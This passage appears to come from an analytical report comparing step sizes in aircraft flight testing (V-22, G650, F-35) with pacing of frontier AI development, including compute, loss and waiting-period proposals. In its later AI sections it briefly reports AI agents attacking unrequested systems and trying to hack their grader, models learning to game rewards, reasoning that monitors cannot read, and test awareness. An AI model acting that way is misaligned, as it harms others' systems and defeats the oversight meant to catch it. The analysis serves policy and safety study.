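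The most likely cause was vortex ring state. A rotor produces lift by pushing air down. If the aircraft sinks quickly with little forward speed, air flows up around the rotor almost as fast as the rotor pushes it down. The rotor then loses lift, and adding power makes the loss worse. Helicopter pilots usually feel a strong vibration first and, if they are high enough, can escape by lowering the nose to gain speed. On a V-22, one rotor can lose lift before the other, which makes the aircraft roll sharply to that side. Turning can trigger this, because the V-22 turns at low speed by tilting one rotor back and the other forward.

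The military's legal investigation listed the fast descent at low airspeed as the primary cause, and the lead crew's poor coordination and awareness as a contributing factor. Two press accounts differ from these findings. The Seattle Times' *After deadly Osprey crashes, Marines' dream machine may face its own demise* (2001) says both aircraft were caught in their own downwash, but the investigators concluded this only about the one that crashed. AIN's *Rotorcraft Update* (2008) calls vortex ring state a contributing factor, although it was central to the primary cause.

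### What the V-22 programme left untested

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001) gives the best account of the cuts. The V-22 programme had planned to test the aircraft's handling under 103 conditions, which varied in speed, weight and rate of descent and included tests for vortex ring state. It cut the plan to 49 conditions to save money and time, then flew only 33. The 16 dropped from the reduced plan were all at high weights, at speeds of 0, 40 or 80 knots. Some of the original 103 conditions had nothing to do with vortex ring state, so not all of the 70 untested conditions were chances to discover that danger.

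The review panel, using a narrower count, found that test pilots flew ten points below 40 knots before the crash, seven of them at descent rates above 800 feet per minute. The pilots wanted to check a warning in their manual against descending faster than that at such low speeds. The crews who would carry out the evaluation said they could work within the limit, and the Navy's aviation command decided not to explore faster descents.

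After the crash, the Navy started a much more thorough series of tests. By the time a second fatal crash grounded the aircraft, the test pilots had completed 57 test events and entered full vortex ring state seven times.

| | Forward speed | Descent rate (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the manual | Below 40 knots | 800 |
| Fastest descents tested before the crash | 8 knots | 1,700 |
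| | 40 knots | 1,600 |
| Crashed aircraft as it lost control | 40 knots | More than 2,000 |
| Seven deliberate entries after the crash | Below 40 knots | 2,600 to 3,900 |

The 800-foot-per-minute limit was therefore cautious, since the slowest descent that produced full vortex ring state in these tests was more than three times as fast. But a pilot could cross that margin quickly. In a simulator, pulling the thrust lever all the way back took the V-22 from level flight to a descent of more than 3,000 feet per minute within three seconds. The test pilots also had less natural warning than in most helicopters.

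The main fault at Marana was too few test points. The programme had checked that the limit was safe, but not what would happen if a crew exceeded it. Engineers had recognised in 1995 that the V-22 could lose lift in this way, and had listed training as the safeguard. But the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, confirmed in a passage quoted by GAO that nobody had expected the violent roll when setting the limits for the evaluation.

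It is less clear that the deleted tests would have revealed the roll. GAO argues that the programme would have learned a great deal about the V-22's handling from them, but it does not list the descent rates planned for those tests. If none came close to 2,600 feet per minute, flying all 103 might still not have revealed the roll.

According to the Navy's own evaluation report, incomplete testing of fast descents also meant that the manual did not warn pilots clearly enough. The warning appeared under "settling with power", a term that naval pilots use for a different problem. The review panel suspected that poor communication was the underlying cause of the accident. Better wording might have saved the crew without another test flight, though the manual could not have described a roll that nobody expected.

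The crash that grounded the V-22 killed four Marines in North Carolina in December 2000. A hydraulic line failed, and a software flaw made the aircraft hard to control when the pilot repeatedly reset the flight controls. Boeing led the software testing but had never run the software with that hydraulic failure. In February 2000, a similar line had failed on another V-22 just after takeoff. The pilot landed at once, mechanics replaced the line, and the aircraft went back into service. The panel saw this as a sign that the programme gave such failures little priority.

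### The G650 crash at Roswell

On 2 April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a takeoff test at Roswell, New Mexico, killing two pilots and two flight test engineers. The crew had set one engine to idle to simulate a failure. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and most of what follows comes from its report, *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012).

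Gulfstream had promised that the G650 could operate from a 6,000-foot runway, so it wanted a low takeoff safety speed, or V2, the speed an aircraft reaches by 35 feet above the ground with one engine out. The target V2 for the accident run was 135 knots, but Gulfstream's recalculation after the crash gave 150 knots.

The error came from reusing an assumption from an earlier Gulfstream jet, the GIV. Calculations from the GIV's lowest possible liftoff speed had given a V2 slightly below the legal minimum, so engineers started from the minimum and worked backwards to the other takeoff speeds. They did the same for the G650. But US regulators had since changed how they defined the minimum, and the G650 could not fly a normal takeoff that slowly. Its airspeed was repeatedly above V2 when it reached 35 feet.

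Gulfstream already had the data to find this mistake. In November 2010, crews had measured the lowest speeds at which the G650 could leave the ground. The engineer who ran the tests also had to analyse them, and finished a draft report only about a week before the crash. The group that set the takeoff speeds did not review the draft until a month after the crash.

Meanwhile, the pilots tried to reach the target by changing their technique. In February, the best attempt used an abrupt pull of 70 to 75 pounds on the controls and was still about 3 knots too fast. On the day of the crash, all 11 completed takeoffs were 4 to 12 knots too fast. On the twelfth, the pilot raised the nose without pausing at the planned angle. The airflow broke away from the right wing, causing it to lose lift (a stall), and the wingtip hit the runway.

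A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and for the G650 that angle was smaller near the ground. Gulfstream had predicted a stall at 13.1 degrees and set the stall warning, which shakes the pilot's controls, to start at 12.3, but the wing stalled at 11.2. In March, engineers had raised the warning threshold by the equivalent of 0.7 degrees because the shaking was interrupting tests. The old setting of 11.6 degrees would also have triggered the warning only after the wing stalled.

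### Two warnings that nobody analysed

The same wing had already stalled twice in takeoff tests. Both times the aircraft rolled 8 degrees to the right, and the crew recovered without touching the ground. The table lists the test team's original explanation for each roll and the angle at which a later analysis found the wing had stalled.

| Flight | Explanation at the time | Stall angle found later |
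|---|---|---|
| 88, November 2010 | The pilot raised the nose too far | 11.6 degrees |
| 132, March 2011 | A sideways disturbance, with a stabilising system switched off | 11.0 degrees |

After flight 88, the crew repeated the test straight away. After flight 132, the pilots and the lead engineer did suspect a stall, but they dropped the idea because the angle had been about 1.5 degrees below the predicted stall angle, even though the flight was evidence that the prediction was wrong.

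Gulfstream had carefully analysed similar rolls on two earlier jets, but those happened during official certification flights, and one ended with a wingtip on the runway and the other with a hard landing. NTSB cites a US Navy test manual that tells teams to stop after any unexpected result until they can explain it. NTSB concluded that the data from the two flights were enough to work out the true stall angle before the crash. AVweb's *NTSB* quotes the board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, as saying the two close calls "should have prompted a yellow flag".

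The G650 team's main fault was therefore failing to stop and analyse. It had enough test points, since it was repeating the same kind of takeoff. The last step was not large either, since the angle of attack had peaked at 10.3 degrees two takeoffs before the crash, less than one degree below the stall angle. Smaller steps would probably not have helped, because the team was relying on the wrong limit.

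A simple stopping rule might have helped. The lead engineer had told the team to abandon a takeoff if the nose initially rose past 11 degrees, but the written test instructions did not include this limit, and nobody on the ground was assigned to enforce it. An engineer on the ground twice pointed out that the nose was high, but the crew carried on.

### How much the schedule mattered

Gulfstream had publicly committed to certifying the G650 by the third quarter of 2011. In July 2010, the Federal Aviation Administration had asked the company to allow more time, and it complained about an "overly aggressive schedule" in a letter dated two days before the crash. One Gulfstream director told investigators that management had avoided extending the schedule because people would then slow down.

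The NTSB press release *Aggressive Test Flight Schedule, Overlooked Errors Led to Stall and Crash* puts the schedule first, but the full report lists it only as a contributing factor, along with weak management of technical work and safety. The report gives the probable cause as the wrong takeoff speeds, the repeated attempts to achieve them and the poor investigation of the earlier rolls. Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed. It conceded that its commitment to an ambitious schedule may have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions.

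The NTSB's more limited claim is persuasive. Pressure alone does not explain why Gulfstream chose the wrong speeds, but it helps explain why the team kept flying after results that should have made it stop. Rushing also failed to keep the programme on schedule. Gulfstream suspended this part of the testing until December 2011, and the G650 was certified in September 2012, about a year late. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because the programme was already behind. The company eventually kept its 6,000-foot promise, partly by increasing takeoff thrust by 5 percent.

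### Cuts in the F-35 programme

In 2007, the F-35 programme chose larger steps. *F-35 Lightning II Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, the Pentagon test office's review of that year, describes a plan to skip intermediate build-up points and fly the end points sooner. The programme would also combine different kinds of tests on more flights, move some of the work to ground laboratories, and give up two test aircraft. The plan was meant to restore the money the contractor held in reserve for unexpected problems.

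The test office objected mainly that skipping test points could waste effort, because crews might have to go back and fly them if the results at the end points raised questions. The office also expected that with fewer aircraft, more problems would surface only in the final operational tests, when they are harder to fix. By 2010, DOT&E was reporting that development would need more time and money than even that year's revised plan allowed. Flights and test points were slightly ahead of plan, so this does not show that the skipped points were to blame.

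A cut in February 2014 was easier to defend. The test office had estimated that the programme would finish testing the Block 2B software 7 to 13 months late. According to DOT&E, the programme then merged the leftover test points from three earlier versions into the Block 2B plan and counted only those that Block 2B needed. Testing superseded software may reveal little about the version pilots will use. Block 2B was still due to finish late, with unfixed problems that would affect operational units. *F-35 Program*, an online forum thread, says a revision cut the remaining Block 2B points from 529 to 243 and calls the effort sloppy. The figures are unofficial, and the thread does not separate redundant tests from useful ones.

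In 2017, the F-35 programme reviewed its remaining tests twice and deleted more points to stay on schedule. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, some of these points were surplus but others were important, including tests of the gun's accuracy against other aircraft and tests needed to validate a combat simulator. The end of testing still slipped into 2018, because most of the delay came from immature systems and newly discovered faults, which deleting test points did little to address.

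Few of the F-35's many later problems show that deleting test points did harm. The F-35A's gun kept missing ground targets, for example, but crews discovered this in tests that the programme had not cut. POGO's *Uncorrected Design Flaws, Cyber Vulnerabilities, and Unreliability Plague the F-35 Program* reports that the aircraft had 873 unresolved deficiencies in November 2019. About 576 dated from the development phase, so testers had already found them but the programme had not fixed them. Some of the other 297 might have been found earlier with more testing, but the total does not show how many.

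The 2007 plan raised the step size, and later cuts reduced the number of test points. The clearest result of both changes was that the programme gave up information and still ran late.

### Safe omissions leave no record

People study these programmes because something went wrong, and nobody investigates when a team drops a test point and nothing happens. Crash reports therefore cannot show how dangerous it usually is to drop one. Suppose 80 percent of programmes cut test points and the cuts have no effect on safety. About 80 percent of the programmes that have a crash will still have cut test points, so an investigator who looks for cuts will usually find some. To measure the risk, researchers would have to compare crash rates in programmes with and without cuts.

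The review panel's figures on aircraft losses, which cover the years before each type entered regular service, show how easily a single case can mislead.

| Aircraft | Flight hours | Major accidents | Accidents per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-22 | 3,883 | 3 | 77 |
| F-14A | 3,813 | 3 | 79 |
| F-16A | 3,993 | 2 | 50 |
| F/A-18A/B | 4,922 | 3 | 61 |

The V-22's accident rate was similar to the fighters', although its accidents killed more people than all the others combined. Each aircraft had only two or three accidents, so the rates are too uncertain to rank. Of the V-22's three accidents, only the one at Marana has a plausible link to dropped test points. One of the others began with miswired sensors and the other with an engine fire.

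Helicopters provide some evidence of omitted tests that turned out fairly well. DOT&E wrote in 2000 that other military rotorcraft programmes had historically not examined vortex ring state and had relied on general restrictions instead. *Dispelling the Myth of the MV-22*, an account of the V-22 tests after the crash, says the team knew of only two earlier flight research projects on it. Yet the review panel counted only six Navy and Marine Corps helicopter accidents from this cause between 1988 and 2001. Five were hard landings with some damage, and one destroyed the aircraft. A Navy safety analyst suspected that investigators had misdiagnosed others.

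Skipping these tests seems to have done helicopter crews relatively little harm. That record was a poor guide for the V-22, because a helicopter that loses lift usually comes down upright, while a V-22 can roll over. A team relying on another aircraft's record therefore has to ask whether its own aircraft would fail in the same way.

The V-22 tests after Marana are a rare record of what a neglected region contained. Pilots were searching for vortex ring state, yet 50 of the 57 test events did not fully produce it. Those 50 events helped locate the boundary of the danger. Dropping one event at random would probably not have hidden the danger, but dropping all 57 would have hidden it completely. The number of points a programme cuts therefore matters less than whether the cuts leave an entire region unexplored.

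Teams also do not choose at random which points to drop. GAO found that a failed test could put a programme's funding at risk, which gave managers a reason to postpone difficult tests. If the points that teams omit without harm are usually easy or duplicate ones, a long record of safe omissions is weak evidence that hard points can be omitted safely.

A programme could collect better evidence by flying a random sample of the test points it plans to drop. If 60 such points produced no unexpected results, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of the rest would. That might justify dropping 1,000 routine measurements of a radio or a fuel gauge. It would offer little reassurance at the edge of the flight envelope, because up to about 50 of 1,000 dropped points could still produce unexpected results, and one can be enough to kill a crew.

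## How large should a step between AI models be?

A trial protocol gives the next dose in milligrams and a flight test plan gives the next speed in knots, but AI developers have no agreed unit for the step between models. They could measure it by training compute, by how well the new model predicts text, or by what the new model can do. A step that is small on one of these scales can be large on another.

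### Fourfold steps in effective compute

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used compute to measure the size of a step in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy called for safety tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and also every three months. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so doubling both the compute and the efficiency of the training methods counts as a fourfold rise. The three-month limit covered improvements that developers make after the main training run.

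A fourfold step is much larger than the 40 percent steps of a cancer trial, but compute also covers a far wider range than doses do. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford research group AIGI, notes that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Ten fourfold steps cover that range.

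The 2023 policy also set a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous level of ability. A model that just met this requirement could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records how the schedule changed:

| Version | Compute interval | Time interval |
|---|---|---|
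| 1.0 (September 2023) | Fourfold | Three months |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Fourfold | Six months of improvements after training |
| 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) | None | A Risk Report every three to six months |

In 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but relaxed the time limit. It had found that testing every three months led teams to run evaluations often rather than make the evaluations more thorough or improve the methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to say how large a buffer should be. That immaturity also undermines the fourfold figure, since a fourfold step is safe only if the tests give at least a fourfold warning.

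Anthropic says that frequent testing takes staff attention, but gives no figures for hours or money. The 2023 policy did call for using 1 percent of compute on elicitation, which means drawing out abilities that a model does not readily show. If that meant 1 percent of each model's training compute, extra tests would add little, because earlier models are so much smaller. The tests on every model so far would total about 1.3 percent of the latest model's training compute with fourfold steps, and about 2 percent with doubling. A cancer trial needs another cohort of patients for every extra dose level, but an AI developer mainly needs more time from skilled testers.

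### From a fixed interval to a judgement

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, a February 2026 rewrite, introduced Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its models' risks and explains whether the benefits justify them. Anthropic also stopped promising to meet the strictest safeguards regardless of what competitors do. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

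Version 3.4 requires a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The company judges what is significant, which lets it respond to improvements that a compute figure would miss but also gives a team in a hurry more room to decide that a step is small.

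Whether the schedule follows compute or the calendar matters most if progress speeds up. In the policy's example of an ordinary year, compute and efficiency each triple, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, effective compute rises fourfold in seven to eight months and threefold in the six months between reports. If progress were twice as fast, effective compute would rise 81-fold in a year. A fourfold rule would then require tests about every four months, while effective compute would rise ninefold between six-monthly reports. Anthropic would have to rely on the separate analyses to catch what happened between those reports.

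Compute has also become a worse measure of what training does to a model. By 2025 developers were putting much more of it into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for attempts that score well. AIGI estimates that a model can learn 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour this way than in pretraining. The effect of a given amount of compute therefore depends on which stage it goes into.

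### OpenAI's proposal for limits on loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different scale in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that most new abilities come from models getting better at predicting text, so developers should track that directly using pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Testers give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". They do the same for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text the model has not seen, and average the results:

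loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*,

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token. A perfect predictor would score zero. Raising *e* to the power of minus the loss turns it back into a typical probability, the geometric mean of all the *p* values.

OpenAI measured its models on internal code that it had kept out of their training. The table lists values that news reports and commentators took from OpenAI's graph, along with the typical probability each value implies.

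| Model or milestone | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40 percent |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41 percent |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42 percent |
| Models begin to solve open maths problems | 0.76 | 47 percent |
| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent |

The range from an early chatbot to a model that produces new mathematics spans less than a quarter of a point. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that expert-level cybersecurity skills also appeared within that range.

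Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring models. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, where people or software read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In drug-trial terms, the proposal sets a maximum dose and a condition for raising it, but not the size of the dose increases below that maximum.

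A ceiling could start to matter soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), published by the evaluation group METR, fitted a trend to OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one. The apparent jump may partly reflect how OpenAI measured loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

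On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in an essay. They called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They argued that limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They did not say in the essay where the first limit should be, so nobody can yet tell whether the proposal would slow anyone down. Nor did they say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

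### What loss leaves out

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December and published the company's own loss curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss can keep falling even after every model passes a given test, when that test can no longer measure the next step.

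Kaplan's main objection is that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, reports that three Claude Sonnet models also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

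The objection also holds over longer periods. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they came out almost three years apart. Anyone who looked only at loss would have concluded that OpenAI had made little progress in that time.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a loss limit. The study covered 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same loss, scores on a general capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models at any loss. The ratio is 52 percent (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent), so a loss limit might roughly halve the pace. Ivanov cautions that the result may not carry over to the leading closed models, especially if a limit made their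 developers focus entirely on later training.

Kaplan worries that companies will do more reinforcement learning if only pretraining is limited. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the warning that this "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained on rewards can learn to earn them in ways its developers did not intend. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. The argument is plausible, but it counts only against limiting pretraining alone, not as part of a wider agreement. Anthropic also competes with OpenAI, and a limit on loss may not affect the two companies equally.

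### Gaming the number

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a company could make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it, so its loss is infinite, but the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but might struggle with subtler ones, such as an unusual training objective. Larsen and colleagues, who work on AI forecasting, suggest letting auditors inspect the training data and briefly retrain a model to see whether its loss drops.

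Honest companies would also get different losses per token for equally good models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. For example, one model might split a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, and another might split it into 1,600 tokens with an average loss of 0.65. The total loss is 1,040 for both, so they predict the passage equally well, but a limit of 0.70 per token would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this problem, and Ivanov made an adjustment of this kind.

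Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so two companies' curves show how fast each is improving but not which is ahead. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. If so, differences in measurement are a weaker objection than the missing reinforcement learning.

### A limit can make the next step larger

While a limit is in force, researchers can keep finding better training methods without using them on a large model. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. When the limit ends, a developer can apply all of it at once.

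In the policy example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a year. If both kept growing at that rate during a one-year limit, the first model released afterwards could use nine times the effective compute of the last one before it. Under Anthropic's old policy, a test would have been due once the increase reached fourfold. A developer could still split the increase into smaller steps, but only if the agreement required it or competitors did the same.

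Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. They argue that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and that developers might lift the limit gradually or not at all. They would prefer an agreement that also restricts research into better pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a reply to Davidmanheim, is more critical, partly because researchers know of no way to get strong evidence that resuming is safe.

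Limiting compute for research is one way to reduce the overhang. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting how much compute companies use to make models more capable, while leaving them free to use the rest for safety. This controls a developer's speed rather than the size of each step. It also requires someone to decide which work counts toward the limit. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless projects than miss important ones, which makes the limit harder to evade but delays useful work.

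### Why a small step in loss can be a large step in ability

A model can improve greatly at a dangerous ability with little change in its loss, because loss is an average over every token in a test and the ability may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand requires expertise, and a new model raises the probability it gives to those tokens from 5 to 50 percent. Each of those tokens then adds ln(10), or about 2.3, less to the total loss, so the average falls by only 0.0023. That is about a tenth of how much the loss of OpenAI's models fell in an ordinary year before 2026.

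Long tasks magnify small improvements as well. If a cyberattack takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes the attack with probability *q*¹⁰⁰.

| Success rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 60 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 98 percent | 82 percent | 13 percent |
| 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |

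Going from 95 to 99 percent raises success on the short task by half and on the long one about sixtyfold. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so the numbers are only illustrative. But a team that tests only short tasks could see steady, modest gains while the risk from long ones rises sharply. This resembles a drug with a steep toxicity curve, except that a developer faces a different curve for every ability. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki also says that nobody knows which abilities to expect between 0.68 and 0.70, and that developers may not be testing for them.

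A lower loss can weaken the check that is supposed to follow each step. The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower loss can do more work without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less of it for monitors to read. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to get worse and models to become more aware that they are being tested. The next step in AI scaling may therefore make some kinds of harm harder to see, unlike a higher dose in a cancer trial, which usually makes toxicity easier to see. This is a good reason to tie a limit to progress in monitoring.

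### The case for and against small increments

The best argument for small steps is that developers cannot list every dangerous ability in advance. If a new model differs only slightly from the last, it should bring fewer surprises at once, and developers can more easily trace a problem to the change that caused it. Safeguards that worked on the previous model are also more likely to work on the new one. Developers call releasing successive models and learning from their use "iterative deployment". It gives schools, companies and governments experience with weaker systems before stronger ones arrive, and it can reveal misuse that developers did not anticipate in laboratory tests.

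But a phase I trial gives each new dose to a few patients, whereas a developer using iterative deployment may give a new model to almost everyone at once. Altman notes in *The Gentle Singularity* that a small misalignment can do a great deal of harm when multiplied by hundreds of millions of people. A developer that wants the full benefit of a small step should therefore also start with a small group of users. A limited release still does not address risks that arise earlier, when the company's own staff use the model.

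Small increments also use up testers' time, as Anthropic found with its three-month schedule. Two hurried evaluations can be worth less than one thorough one, particularly if both miss the same thing. Suppose an evaluation has a 70 percent chance of detecting a dangerous ability. Two evaluations that fail for unrelated reasons would together detect it 91 percent of the time. But if the second always misses what the first misses, the chance stays at 70 percent, and the extra test may only make the team more confident.

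A steady rise in risk can also pass every check if each model only has to be about as safe as the last. If a rule allows the rate of some harmful behaviour to rise by up to 20 percent per model, ten models can raise it sixfold without breaking the rule. The 3+3 design avoids this because its limit on toxicity is the same at every dose. Anthropic's rule for separate analyses partly avoids it too, since it compares a new model with those whose risks the company has already analysed, so several small gains can together require a new analysis. But the rule only requires the company to write the analysis, not to halt, and later models are then compared with the newly analysed one. Pachocki's fixed limits would work better here if developers agreed on a number.

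### Using more than one scale

Kaplan suggests tracking loss alongside a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures could support a waiting period between models as well as a limit on their abilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute. Some of these are harder to define than loss. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated research, which it says "has proven difficult to operationalize".

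Two imperfect scales can each catch steps that the other misses. A developer could stop for a full evaluation whenever loss falls by 0.02 or the capability index rises by 10 points. Going from GPT-4o to o1 would have triggered an evaluation because the index rose by 15.5 points, although loss stayed the same. Going from o3 to GPT-4.5 would also have triggered one because loss fell by 0.026, although the index dropped. Both thresholds are arbitrary, as fourfold largely was, and a developer would have to adjust them after seeing how often steps of that size brought unwelcome surprises.

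## How long should AI developers wait between steps, and what does waiting cost?

Developers can use a jump in measured capability to decide when to stop and test a model, but not to decide how long to wait before moving on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a US law barring companies from using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one until 60 to 90 days have passed. Under his proposal, a government agency could later lengthen the wait substantially.

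The proposal targets recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Companies already do this in modest ways, such as having a model write code that filters training data. At the extreme, a model might build its successor without human involvement, and the successor might do the same. Amodei writes that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

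Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the gap between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had recently fallen below their initial price. They rose about 8 percent on the morning of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors think of waiting.

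The company also moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused the delay, and that it would get longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who moved in recent months. Anthropic says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

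### Why slow down, and why not stop?

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* had given two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm.

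He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

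Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are very large, and that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely.

The last of these arguments matters most, because a slightly slower pace is enough only if the remaining safety problems can be solved in the extra time it provides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that they can be without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts that careful work and moderate caution will be enough for much stronger ones.

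### How much time a wait would buy

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated how much waiting between steps would delay superintelligence. They used a model for forecasting AI milestones from the AI Futures Project, a research group that defines superintelligence as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

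Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published similar estimates for two earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The table combines both sets of figures.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
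| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

The delays are modest because researchers keep working during the wait, using the best model whose waiting period is over. That model is only slightly worse than the new one.

As a simplified example, suppose the speed of AI research depends on the best model researchers are allowed to use, and doubles every six months as models improve. Researchers limited to a 60-day-old model would work at 2^(−60/182), or about 80 percent, of the speed they would have with the newest one. At 80 percent speed, a year's worth of research takes 91 extra days. The delay grows for as long as the limit applies, so it can become longer than the 60-day wait.

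The percentage depends on how fast models are improving:

| Time for research speed to double | Speed with a 14-day-old model | Speed with a 60-day-old model | Speed with a 90-day-old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 97 percent | 89 percent | 84 percent |
| 6 months | 95 percent | 80 percent | 71 percent |
| 2 months | 85 percent | 50 percent | 36 percent |

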